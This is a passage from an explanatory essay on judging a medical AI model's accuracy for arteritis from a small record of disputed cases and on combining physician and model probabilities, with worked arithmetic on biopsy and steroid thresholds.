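In the earlier example, only five of the 400 fever patients led to a dispute about arteritis, and the model was right about four of them, or 80%. Huang's warning about luck applies here, because among 20 models that were no better than a coin toss in such cases, about four would do at least that well.

The hospital could also use the model's record in other disagreements, where it was right 70% of the time. If the hospital starts from that figure and gives it the weight of ten cases, its estimate for arteritis is (7 + 4)/(10 + 5), or 73%. A skeptic who starts from 30% with the same weight gets 47%. Five arteritis cases are too few to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

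A trial would be impractical, since at this rate finding 1,500 disputed cases would take 120,000 fever patients. The overall record is mostly about other diseases, so acting on it isn't justified. But both estimates are far above the 5% needed to justify a biopsy, so the model's record, though limited, is already enough for that.

### Combining the two judgments

The hospital could also combine the two judgments, but the evidence on doing this is mixed. An essay in *JAMA* relies on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarized by epocrates, in which pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians.

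The fever patients show why this happens. The physicians and the model were both right about 240 patients, and only one side was right about another 80. A physician who sees both answers and picks the right one in a share *c* of those 80 cases will be right about 240 + 80*c* patients. If she chooses no better than chance, she will be right about 280, which is more than the physicians' 264 but fewer than the model's 296. To beat the model, she has to choose correctly in more than 70% of the 80 cases, which is the share the model got right. A better model would raise that threshold. Experts may also struggle to reach it, because many studies find that people are reluctant to use algorithms, and this reluctance is strongest among experts.

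Those results are for people combining judgments in their heads, which Meehl warned against. A fixed formula can do better. For example, a mixture of the AIA Forecaster and the market price beat either one alone. But the formula's weights have to come from past cases.

Suppose the woman's physicians give arteritis a 5% chance and the model gives it 60%. A simple average is about 33%. If arteritis affects 10% of similar patients and the two sides used entirely separate evidence, multiplying the odds gives

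(0.05/0.95) × (0.60/0.40) ÷ (0.10/0.90) ≈ 0.71,

or a probability of about 42%. Their evidence overlaps, because both read the same chart, so 42% isn't exact. Both figures are still well above the 5% that would justify a biopsy and well below the 80% that would justify steroids if a wrong dose did four times as much harm as a right one did good. Her physicians can order the biopsy without first deciding whom to believe.
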